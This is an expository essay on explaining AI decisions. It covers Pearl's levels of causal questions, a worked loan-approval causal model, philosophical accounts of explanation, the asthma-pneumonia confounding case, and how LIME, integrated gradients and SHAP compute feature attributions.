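# Causes, Patterns and Symbols in Explaining AI Decisions

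## Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Its first wave came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest then faded for years. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the revival to evidence that many AI applications were not widely adopted because of ethical concerns and users' lack of trust. Researchers have since developed many methods but agree little on what these should deliver. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, remarks that researchers now depend on surveys of surveys, and blames the disorder on neglect of causal models.

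A decision, in the broad sense that Miller also uses, is any output of an AI system that settles something, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or an answer to a question. Features are the inputs a model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income. A model is opaque when its owner hides the computation from outsiders, or when people can inspect the computation but it is too complex for anyone to follow.

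Most such models come from fitting a mathematical function to data. A lender, for example, may have records of past borrowers' income, savings and whether they repaid. Fitting means adjusting the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The fitted function then estimates how likely someone with a given income and savings is to repay. It captures an association, a pattern in which quantities vary together for whatever reason. Borrowers with more savings may repay more often because savings cover the instalments in a bad month, or because steady work leads to both savings and repayment. The fitted function can be the same in either case. The reason hardly matters for ranking new applicants from the same population, but it does matter for predicting the effect of a change, such as an increase in someone's savings.

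### The loan example

A structural causal model specifies what causes what. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four components: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; a function for each of these, which computes its value from its causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are set, the functions determine everything else.

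Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the idea with a person whom a lender has refused. The lender's rule weighs income and savings, and in the world around the rule people put aside three tenths of what they earn:

- savings = 0.3 × income + U
- score = income + 5 × savings
- the lender approves if the score is at least 225,000

All amounts are in dollars, and income is annual. U stands for everything other than income that affects a person's savings, such as an inheritance or a sick parent. The refused applicant earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000, so her score is 200,000. Three tenths of her income is 22,500, so her U is 2,500.

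Karimi and colleagues describe only one applicant, so the population figures here are invented. Income averages 80,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, U averages 8,000 with a standard deviation of 8,000, and the two are normally distributed and independent of each other. Average savings are therefore 32,000 and the average score is 240,000, well above the threshold. Because the lender's rule and all the other equations are known, anyone can check an explanation against the truth, which is rarely possible with a real model.

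In the savings equation, income affects savings, but not the reverse. Algebra permits income = (savings − U) / 0.3, but in this example depositing money does not raise anyone's income. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore write an arrow in place of the equals sign. The direction also determines what it means to intervene, that is, to set a variable from outside. An intervention replaces the variable's own equation with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Setting savings to 25,000 is written do(savings = 25,000).

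### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop this framework. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them.

| Level | Pearl's example | A loan question of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? | What do people with savings of 25,000 earn on average? |
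| Intervention (doing) | Will aspirin cure my headache if I take it? | What would people earn on average if a decree set everyone's savings to 25,000? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Did the aspirin stop my headache? | What would this applicant have saved had she earned 79,000? |

The answer to a question about association is P(y | x), the probability of y given that x is observed. For a question about intervention, it is P(y | do(x)). For a counterfactual question, it is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

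A simple dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues separates seeing from doing. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their sum and their difference. If the person honestly reports a sum of 2, the difference must be 0, since both dice show one. If the person instead writes down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 remains one sixth, as it was before any report, because changing the report doesn't change the dice.

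Savings and income behave in a similar way. Suppose we learn that a person has saved 25,000, which is 7,000 below average. Low savings are partly a sign of low income, so we should also lower our estimate of that person's income. Savings have a standard deviation of 10,000 (the square root of 6,000² + 8,000²). The slope of income on savings is their covariance divided by the variance of savings, which is 0.3 × 20,000² / 10,000² = 1.2. Expected income therefore drops by 1.2 × 7,000 = 8,400, to 71,600. Suppose instead that a decree sets everyone's savings to 25,000 by taking money from some accounts and adding money to others. The decree replaces the savings equation but leaves the equations for the causes of savings unchanged, so average income stays at 80,000.

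The gap disappears in the other direction. People who happen to earn 79,000 and people whose employers set their pay at 79,000 have the same average savings in this model, 31,700, because nothing links income and savings except income's effect on savings. So an association can coincide with a causal effect, but we can't tell whether it does from the association alone.

Observing and intervening can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a drug helps. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74 per cent of people who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if everybody took it, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would. A quarter of this population has a natural resistance to the disease. Only resistant people show a particular symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients who show it. The drug kills anyone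 who isn't resistant, but most people who take it are resistant, so most of them survive.

A counterfactual question is about a case whose outcome is already known. We answer it with a structural causal model by inferring the background factors from what happened, making the change, and recomputing the outcome. For the applicant, the first step gives U = 2,500. With income set to 79,000, her savings become 23,700 + 2,500 = 26,200. The population average at that income, 31,700, would overestimate her savings because she saves less than most people who earn what she does.

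Applying the same three steps to the drug shows that about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with it, while about 89 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. The doctors in this imaginary population were therefore choosing well, but giving the drug to everyone would have killed most of the patients who survived without it. Neither the survival rates nor a trial could measure these percentages directly, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

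### Why more data do not settle it

Pearl's rule is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about interventions and observations. Data from a lower level isn't enough to answer a question at a higher one, however large the dataset.

A rival to the loan model shows why. In the rival, savings come first and income depends on them, perhaps because money in the bank pays for training:

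- income = 41,600 + 1.2 × savings + V

In the rival model, savings are normal with mean 32,000 and standard deviation 10,000, and V is an independent normal background factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 16,000. This model generates the same joint distribution of incomes and savings as the original, so any number of records of the two quantities would fit both models equally well. But a decree that sets savings to 25,000 lowers average income to 71,600 in the rival model and leaves it at 80,000 in the original.

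Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model there is another that matches it on all observations but differs on the effect of some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states the same result. Knowing the effects of all interventions is likewise not enough to determine the counterfactuals, except in some models, such as fully deterministic ones. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being such an exception.

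Experiments that leave a counterfactual open are harder to picture, but the loan example can be changed to give one. Suppose that people's habits reverse above an income of 77,000, so that someone who would save 5,500 less than usual on a lower salary would save 5,500 more than usual on a higher one. Because U is spread symmetrically around its mean, the distribution of savings at each income stays the same. Neither observation nor an experiment that assigns each person a single income can detect the change, yet the applicant would now have saved 37,200 on an income of 79,000 and got her loan. Nobody believes that savers behave this way, but that disbelief rests on a view of how people behave, which does not come from such experiments.

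That is how causal inference gets anywhere: it adds assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the whole discipline as requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof of impossibility. Pearl gives the standard recipe. If a recorded variable Z accounts for every non-causal connection between X and Y, then

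- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

and ordinary observation supplies every term on the right. In the drug example the symptom can serve as Z. About 24 per cent of the population show it, and all the drug's takers among them survive. Among the other 76 per cent, fewer than 2 in 100 takers do. Weighting the two survival rates by the size of the groups gives 25 per cent, the true effect of treating everyone, without any experiment. The calculation is only as good as the assumption behind it, and in Pearl's own three-variable example the data contain nothing that could test that assumption.

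Fitted models belong on the first level for the same reason. In 2018 Pearl placed deep learning there, alongside textbook curve-fitting, arguing that its training optimises some property of observed data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also places supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, algorithms that try out actions and record what follows, at the level of intervention. Pearl's paper also makes sweeping claims about what the learning machines of its day could not do, and these are now out of date. His point about where the data come from and what assumptions accompany them still holds, whatever the model's size or design.

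### Questions about the model and questions about the world

The questions so far have all been about people, incomes and drugs. Explaining AI decisions adds a second system, the model, which has its own causes and effects. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the two systems by giving each feature two variables, one for the true property of the person or object and one for the number that goes into the algorithm. These variables are normally equal. An intervention on the input changes the number but not the true property, and the output then depends on the changed number.

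Typing 79,000 instead of 75,000 into the applicant's income field raises her score by 4,000, to 204,000. If her employer raises her salary to 79,000, her savings also grow by 1,200, and her score reaches 210,000. Each extra dollar of salary therefore raises her score by two and a half points, compared with one point for a dollar added only in the field, which matters to anyone advising her on what to change. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) draws the same contrast between treating features as inputs that can be changed independently and treating them as variables linked by a causal model.

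In diagnosis, cause and effect can run in opposite directions in the patient and in the model. An infection causes a fever, but in a diagnostic model the temperature field is a cause of the output "infection". Lowering the number in that field may change the diagnosis, and so may lowering the patient's temperature with a pill, but the infection remains in both cases.

Whether a feature "matters", and in which direction, therefore depends on the question. *Null importance* (2026) lists several ways a feature can be relevant: it may be associated with the outcome, add information beyond the other variables, improve predictions, change the fitted function's output, or have a causal effect. Suppose the loan form also asks for rent, which the lender's rule ignores. People with high incomes tend to pay high rents, so high rent is associated with approval. Editing the rent field doesn't change the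 score, but an actual rent increase would reduce the applicant's savings and lower her score.

Questions about the model have a large practical advantage because someone with access can run the experiment. A patient cannot both take and not take a drug, but the same application can go through the same model a thousand times with one field altered. Each run gives the counterfactual output for exactly that case, provided the computation is deterministic or the random draws stay the same between runs. This requires no theory of how people save, but the runs give no information about salaries, rents or infections.

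Miller matches everyday questions to Pearl's levels by the reasoning they require: "what" questions need associations, "how" questions need interventions, and "why" questions need counterfactuals, because answering them means undoing an event and simulating what would have followed. Karimi also sorts questions by whether they concern the data, the model or an individual decision, and argues that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering all of them. The argument for necessity is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that coincides exactly with what the true causal model predicts, and much of the conclusion follows from that definition. A loan officer who wants to know only whether the rule uses the rent field can find out without a model of the housing market.

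"Why was I refused?" is still ambiguous. The applicant may want to know how an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 led to a refusal, which the lender can answer from its own computer. Or the question may be about how the applicant came to have 25,000 in savings and how a different salary would have changed that sum. Answering this requires the savings equation, which is not in the lender's rule.

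## Theoretical and practical explanation

An explanation of why the applicant was refused a loan could help a researcher who wants to know how loan decisions come about in general, or the applicant, who wants to know what to do next. A theoretical explanation is a general account of how a kind of outcome arises, and it should be true and cover a wide range of cases. A practical explanation is for someone who must act on a particular decision, and it succeeds if acting on it works.

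There is no standard pair of terms for this distinction. Beckers's *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) contrasts "action-guiding" explanations with explanations of a model's own behaviour. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* keeps the word "explanation" for science and uses "understanding" for what the users of an AI system need. The distinction is old. Aristotle compared people who know that lean meat is healthy, but not which meats are lean, with people who know only that chicken is healthy. He expected the second group to do more for people's health.

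A general explanation may be true but useless in practice. Newton's laws imply that if the Earth were massive enough, a ball thrown at a window would drop to the ground before reaching it, but this doesn't help someone whose window has been broken. Knowledge may also be useful without much theory behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. For AI, it is an open question whether a practical explanation has to identify causes or whether the patterns that models learn can be enough.

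### Deriving events from regularities

The philosopher Carl Hempel developed the best-known account of explanation that does without causes. To explain an event, in his view, is to derive it from laws. Páez sets out the scheme:

- L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (general laws)
- C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ (the particular circumstances)
- therefore E (the event)

The premises, which state the laws and the circumstances, must be true, and E must follow from them. If the laws are statistical, the premises must make E highly probable. Anyone who had made the same argument before the event would have predicted it.

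Deriving an event from a general rule and a particular fact isn't enough to explain it. Suppose that a storm follows whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply, and that the reading dropped sharply this morning. The storm follows from these premises, but the drop in the reading doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure accounts for both. The derivation helps us predict the storm but not prevent it, since holding the barometer's needle in place won't keep the storm away.

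The flagpole and its shadow present a different difficulty, because here one quantity does affect the other. A pole's height equals the length of its shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and we can derive either length from the other. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the other way round. Hempel's scheme doesn't account for this asymmetry, because both derivations are equally valid.

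Hempel's scheme nevertheless seems to suit AI, since a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by fixed arithmetic. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, combine with the input to explain a classification in Hempel's sense, however many weights there are. Páez objects that the weights are particular facts about one artefact, whereas Hempel required general laws. That is a fair reading of Hempel. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many other settings would fit the training data equally well. This doesn't follow, because the network's owner can read off the weights that training produced.

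A more serious problem is that such a derivation exists for every output of every network. An applicant who received a billion weights could use them to confirm the refusal, but she could not learn from the list alone what to change.

### What makes a strategy work

Long before Hempel, Bertrand Russell had concluded that advanced science has no need of causes. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) summarises his 1913 paper as claiming that laws of association, which state how quantities go together, are the only laws there are, and that causal principles cannot be derived from them. The equation relating force, mass and acceleration is a law of association. It can be used to calculate the force from the acceleration or the acceleration from the force, and it contains no term for cause.

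Cartwright accepts that causal laws can't be derived from laws of association, but denies that we can do without causal laws. Her argument starts from a letter she received from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures college teachers. The company wrote that it would not be true to say she would live longer if she owned one of its life insurance policies. Yet its policyholders did live longer, on average, than the customers of insurers that serve the general public. Presumably college teachers tend to live longer than most people, whoever insures them, so the association is real even though buying a policy doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

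Giving up smoking is an effective way to live longer, but buying the insurance policy is not. Both are associated with a longer life, so the association alone doesn't show which one works. The difference doesn't depend on what people believe or want. Cartwright recalls that French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps helped to stop malaria and burying contaminated blankets did not.

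It is tempting to call a strategy S effective for a goal G if P(G | S) > P(G), but the insurance policy passes that test. Cartwright therefore holds the other causes of the goal fixed. In her account, S is effective in a given situation if

- Σ_j P(G | S, K_j) P(K_j) > Σ_j P(G | K_j) P(K_j)

where each K_j is one combination of the other causes of G that is possible in that situation. The left-hand side has the same form as Pearl's formula for P(y | do(x)), with K_j in place of Z. Ordinary observation can supply every probability in it. What observation can't supply is the list of factors that belong in K_j, because that list must contain all the other causes of G and nothing else.

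A dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley shows why the list matters. The university admitted a much smaller proportion of women than of men, which looked like discrimination. When statisticians compared applicants within each of the 85 departments, the gap disappeared in most of them, and some departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Cartwright asks us to imagine that the gap had disappeared when the statisticians sorted applicants by how well they could roller-skate. Nobody would have accepted that as a defence, although the arithmetic could have been the same. We treat the cases differently because we believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejections and that roller-skating doesn't.

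Cartwright acknowledges that her account of causation is circular. According to her, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that holds all the other causes of E fixed. Because this condition itself refers to causes, it does not define causation, and it is little help to someone who starts with no causal knowledge. But her argument against Russell doesn't require a definition, only that two worlds could share all their laws of association and differ in which strategies work. The two loan models that fit the same records are an example, since a decree on savings changes average income in one but not in the other.

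Russell's view is still partly right. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse with equations that work in either direction, because nobody is trying to change the moon's motion.

### Explanations that people can act on

In 2003, the philosopher of science James Woodward built the link between explaining and acting into a definition of explanation. On his definition, an explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a generalisation relating changes in X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true, and the generalisation must also give the right value of Y for at least one intervention on X that would change Y. In a passage Beckers quotes, Woodward describes an explanation as something that can answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question".

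An intervention on X, in Woodward's sense, overrides whatever normally determines X, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to Y's other causes. Holding the barometer's needle in place fixes the reading but does not prevent the storm. Shining a torch on the tip of the shadow shortens it but does not change the pole's height, whereas sawing two metres off the pole also shortens the shadow. The definition therefore gives the right answer in these cases, which are counterexamples to Hempel's scheme.

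It also applies to both theoretical and practical explanation. A theorist wants a generalisation that holds under many interventions in many circumstances. Someone dealing with a decision may need only one intervention, provided she can carry it out.

Beckers adds that she also needs to know what to leave alone. In his extension of the loan model, people with savings of more than a million rent a safety deposit box at the bank, so everybody with a box gets a loan. A model could learn this pattern, and having a box would then be a perfectly reliable sign of approval, but it would be absurd to advise a refused applicant to rent one. Savings of 45,001, by contrast, guarantee approval whatever the applicant's income, because five times 45,001 exceeds the threshold of 225,000.

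Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 and has 25,000 from other sources. Her savings are 0.3 × 50,000 + 25,000 = 40,000 and her score is 250,000, so she qualifies. The bank tells her that her income and the 25,000 are sufficient for a loan. She concludes that she doesn't need all her savings and spends 20,000 of them. Her score drops to 150,000 and the bank refuses her. The bank's explanation was true only as long as nobody changed her savings.

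Beckers makes such conditions explicit with three notions of sufficiency. In each, setting X = x guarantees Y = y for all values of the background variables, but the notions differ in the circumstances the guarantee covers.

| Notion | When setting X = x guarantees Y = y |
|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | When nobody intervenes on any other variable |
| Strong sufficiency along N | When nobody intervenes on the variables in N, whatever anyone does to the rest |
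| Direct sufficiency | Whatever values anyone gives to the other variables |

The set N contains Y and the variables through which X influences Y, and X = x must itself fix all their values. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for a loan. An income of 50,000 with 25,000 from other sources is only weakly sufficient in general, but it is strongly sufficient along the set that contains savings and approval. So the bank should have told the applicant that she qualified as long as she left her savings alone.

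These definitions cover explanations that guarantee an outcome. Beckers offers counterfactual explanations for someone who wants to reverse an outcome that has already occurred. They identify a change in input that would have changed the output. All of this assumes a perfect, deterministic causal model of the world that produces the inputs, and he admits that such models are notoriously hard to obtain. Many methods avoid the problem by assuming that no input affects any other. Under that assumption, several of his notions become indistinguishable and the warning about savings is lost.

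### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which a correct pattern would have led to dangerous advice. Models trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals typically sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Without that care, they would have been more likely to die than the others.

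The following figures for 2,000 pneumonia patients are invented but reproduce the effect. They assume that admission to intensive care was random among patients with asthma and random among those without.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 30 of 100 died (30%) | 75 of 1,000 died (7.5%) |
| No asthma | 4 of 100 died (4%) | 108 of 900 died (12%) | 112 of 1,000 died (11.2%) |

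A model that is told only whether a patient has asthma should predict a 7.5 per cent risk of death for patients who have it and 11.2 per cent for those who don't. If a doctor asks why a patient's predicted risk is low, "because she has asthma" is a faithful answer. Yet patients with asthma died more often than patients without it, both in intensive care and on the ward.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 places in intensive care and uses the predictions to decide who needs them. It gives all the places to patients without asthma, of whom 40 die, and sends the patients with asthma to the ward, where 300 die. That makes 340 deaths, compared with 187 before. If it had given all the places to the patients with asthma, 50 of them would have died, along with 120 of the others, for a total of 170.

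To choose between these policies, the hospital needs P(death | do(ward), asthma), which is 30 per cent, but the model gives P(death | asthma), which is 7.5 per cent. The table contains both figures only because patients were assigned at random between the ward and intensive care. In practice, doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, so even a comparison within one row would mix the effect of the care with the effect of being very ill.

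Caruana's team therefore preferred a more transparent model, in which they could adjust the weight on asthma to fit medical knowledge. This works when someone notices that a pattern is odd. But treatment affects the recorded outcomes of all patients, not just those with asthma, and a misleading pattern that looks plausible will stay in the model. Reading the pattern is useful, but judging what would happen if doctors acted on it requires medical knowledge from outside the model.

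The original pattern was also right for some purposes. A hospital forecasting how many of its pneumonia patients will die next month, if admissions continue as they are, should use the low figure for patients with asthma, because correcting it would make the forecast worse.

### Does every explanation need a causal model?

Karimi's claim that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanation goes further than Cartwright's. Sufficiency is hard to dispute, since the true model determines the answers at all three of Pearl's levels. The necessity theorem concerns six questions about the data, the model and its decisions. It states that any causal model that differs from the true one in an equation, or in the distribution of the background variables, answers at least one of them wrongly.

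The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models in the class under consideration disagree on at least one of the six questions. Together with Karimi's definition of a correct answer as whatever the true model gives, this assumption already amounts to the theorem. It also does not hold automatically. Suppose we measure the background factor in the savings equation in units of two dollars, so that savings = 0.3 × income + 2W. The equation and the distribution both change, but every prediction about incomes, savings and loans stays the same. We must either exclude such pairs of models from the start or count a change of unit as a mistake.

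Even if we accept the assumption, the theorem is about answering all six questions, and most people need to answer only one. The rival loan model fits the records as well as the original, and a bank that never intervenes on savings or income may have no practical reason to replace it.

Karimi anticipates the complaint that his result is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor from the available inputs, which researchers try to approach although they rarely have it. The comparison is helpful, but people already wanted fewer errors before anyone defined an optimal classifier. Karimi needs a similar reason for making the true causal model the standard for explanation, and Cartwright's argument provides one only where somebody intends to act. He comes close to saying so in his practical advice, where he grants that explanations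 based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the necessary amount of causal knowledge depends on a person's objective.

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman doubts that causes belong in explanations of AI models at all. He argues that a model is a mathematical object, which many different computers can run, and that its output depends on its input much as a sum depends on the numbers we add. Much of Woodward's account still applies. We can ask what the output would have been for another input, and changing the input affects the output only through the function. As with the flagpole, the difficulty is that we can calculate in both directions, from the savings to the score and from a desired score to the savings. To recover the direction of explanation, Buijsman appeals to the order in which any computer has to carry out the steps.

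That order, however, is a causal fact about computers, and a computer produces the actual refusal. Suppose a faulty online form drops the last digit of the savings field. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 31,000 should score 230,000 and get her loan, but the computer uses savings of 3,100, calculates a score of 90,500 and refuses her. For the applicant, the bug explains the refusal, even though Buijsman assigns bugs and malfunctions to the implementation and not to the model itself.

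His view is more convincing for what he calls explanations by constraint, and one of his examples is a limit on fairness. Suppose a lender wants the same approval rate in two groups. It also wants to approve people who would repay at the same rate in both groups, and likewise people who would default. If a share p of a group would repay, and the lender approves a fraction a of these people and a fraction b of the rest, then

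- approval rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. It then approves 74 per cent of a group in which 90 per cent would repay, but only 56 per cent of a group in which 60 per cent would. The groups' approval rates can be equal only if both would repay equally often, or if the lender approves people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, which makes its decisions unrelated to repayment. No change to the software can avoid this, and a lender who understands why can stop trying. This explanation is practical, although it cites no cause. To change how often people repay, however, the lender would need to know about causes.

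### Judging explanations by their results

Medicine offers some of the best evidence that people can act well without understanding why their actions work. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Confidence in a plausible mechanism, however, has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

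If medical theories are this unreliable, perhaps a doctor should care less about whether a model is intelligible than about whether anyone has tested its accuracy. A less accurate model misses more cases of disease, and understanding its reasoning does little to help the patients whose illness it misses.

This is a good argument against demanding mechanisms, but it doesn't show that doctors can do without causes. A randomised trial is an intervention, so it estimates P(recovery | do(drug)), though how the drug leads to recovery may remain completely unknown. Doctors who prescribe lithium know what effects it causes, but not how it causes them.

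Accuracy on past records is weaker evidence than the kind a drug trial provides. The pneumonia predictions in the invented table are as accurate as the information allows, yet using them to allocate intensive care would nearly double the number of deaths. An equivalent trial would compare the health of patients whose clinicians use the system with that of patients whose clinicians don't.

For some medical tasks, tested accuracy comes close to being enough. A patient already has or doesn't have diabetic eye disease when the camera photographs her retina, and the model's output can't change that. If doctors know from other research how to treat the disease, a reliable reading of the photograph may be all they need from the model.

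Páez would judge explanations throughout AI by their results. Scientific explanations have to be true, but Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations of opaque models usually can't meet this requirement. Understanding is less strict, because people can gain it from idealisations they know are partly false. For example, a user might understand an opaque model through a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short decision tree. The surrogate can't match the original everywhere, or there would be no need for the original. In his later chapter, Páez proposes testing understanding by what people can do with it, such as answering what-if questions or repairing or improving the system. The right test depends on the person, since a doctor and a programmer need to do different things.

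Judging explanations by their use lets researchers measure success, but they first have to choose the task. A surrogate with the rule "asthma, therefore lower risk" would help people predict the pneumonia model's outputs but mislead them about which patients to admit. Páez recognises this problem: he writes that a surrogate has to be "causal enough" for its users, and that the depth required depends on the context. Judging by use can therefore show how much causal knowledge a task requires, but it doesn't remove the requirement.

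An explanation can also be useful and still leave out something that matters. Suppose a lender's model counts an applicant's postcode against her, and the lender tells her only that another 5,000 in savings would get her the loan. She saves the money and gets the loan, so the explanation was useful, but she never had the chance to object to the use of her postcode. To contest a decision, a person needs to know what produced it, which is a separate question from whether that was a good reason for it.

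### When a pattern is enough

Someone who sees the barometer fall and takes an umbrella is sensibly relying on an association. They also use the causal knowledge that umbrellas keep people dry, but they don't have to get it from the barometer. Many uses of predictive models are like this. A hospital can plan its staffing from a forecast of admissions, and a bank can set money aside for the defaults it expects. Both need to know what is likely to happen, and neither is trying to change its causes.

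People need to know the causes of an outcome when they want to change it, for example by choosing a treatment or advising an applicant on how to get a loan. Which causes they need to know depends on the action. To find out whether correcting an entry on the form would reverse a refusal, they only need to know how the lender's software responds. To advise the applicant about taking a better-paid job, they also need to know how income affects savings.

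A forecast can fail if the conditions behind it change. If hospitals no longer sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, the low estimate of their risk would soon be wrong, and only someone who knew why the estimate was low would expect this. Karimi points out that when circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes. Someone who knows the mechanisms can therefore revise one part of a forecast and keep the others.

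People may also change their behaviour because of the forecast. A bank could identify creditworthy applicants by their safety deposit boxes as long as nobody outside the bank knew about it. Once applicants found out, people with no savings would start renting boxes, and having one would no longer indicate that a person could repay a loan.

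## Feature attribution and what its scores measure

A common way to explain an AI decision is to list the features with a number beside each. The refused applicant's score was 200,000, which is 40,000 below the average of 240,000. Such a list would divide that 40,000 into an amount for her income and an amount for her savings. Methods that produce these numbers are called feature attribution methods. For an image, each pixel is a feature, and software displays the numbers as a heat map, or saliency map.

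Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Each defines importance through choices users rarely see, such as what to compare the case with and what it means for a feature to be absent. The lender's rule is simple enough to show how these choices affect the scores.

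### How three methods compute their scores

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model near one case with a simpler model, usually a linear one. It draws random points z close to the case, runs each of them through the model f, and looks for the weights w that best reproduce the outputs. A common version minimises

- the average over the points z of (f(z) − w₀ − Σ_j w_j z_j)², plus λ Σ_j w_j²

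where the second term keeps the weights small. If λ is negligible, LIME gives income a weight of 1 and savings a weight of 5 for the lender's score. These weights are slopes. They give the change in the score for each extra dollar, and they don't divide up the gap of 40,000.

LIME's weights depend on how far from the applicant we draw the points. Suppose we apply LIME to the decision instead of the score and draw points within 1,000 dollars of the applicant's income and savings. The highest score among them is 206,000, so the lender refuses every one, and both weights are zero. If we drew points from further away, so that some scored above the threshold, the weights would be positive.

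Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the case x with a baseline x′ that the user chooses, such as an entirely black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies this average by the feature's total change:

- score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

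Averaging the slope matters when the function flattens out. Suppose the lender counted savings only up to 30,000. For someone with 50,000, one more dollar adds nothing, so the slope at that point is zero, even though savings contribute 150,000 to the score. From zero to 50,000, the slope is 5 for the first 60 per cent of the path and zero for the rest, so the average is 3, and 3 × 50,000 gives the correct 150,000.

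The scores also depend on the baseline. If we compare the refused applicant with the average person, her income gets −5,000 and her savings −35,000. If we compare her with a blank form, the scores are +75,000 and +125,000. If we compare her with someone who earns 60,000, has saved 33,000 and just qualifies, the scores are +15,000 and −40,000. Her income counts against her in the first comparison and for her in the other two, although the rule and the applicant are the same.

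SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members. Let v(T) be the prediction when we know only the features in the set T. The amount that a feature adds depends on which others we already know, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which we could learn them:

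- φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over all sets T that leave out feature i, n is the number of features, and |T| is the number in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With two features, each order has a weight of one half. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

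### What to put in the empty fields

The formula leaves open what v(T) is. The lender's rule can't run on income alone, so something has to go in the savings field. Independent filling draws the missing features from the whole population, whatever the known features are. Association-based filling draws them from people who share the applicant's known features:

- independent: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]
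- association-based: v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. In the loan example, people who earn 75,000 have saved 30,500 on average, and people who have saved 25,000 earn 71,600 on average. These averages give the following expected scores.

| What we know about the applicant | Independent filling | Association-based filling |
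|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Income | 235,000 | 227,500 |
| Savings | 205,000 | 196,600 |
| Both | 200,000 | 200,000 |

With independent filling, the Shapley values are −5,000 for her income and −35,000 for her savings, because learning each one lowers the expected score by that amount, whichever we learn first.

With association-based filling, the order in which we learn the features matters. Learning her income first lowers the expected score by 12,500. If we already know her savings, learning her income raises the expected score by 3,400, because she earns more than most people who have saved so little. The average change is −4,550. Learning her savings lowers the expected score by 43,400 if we learn them first and by 27,500 if we already know her income, an average change of −35,450.

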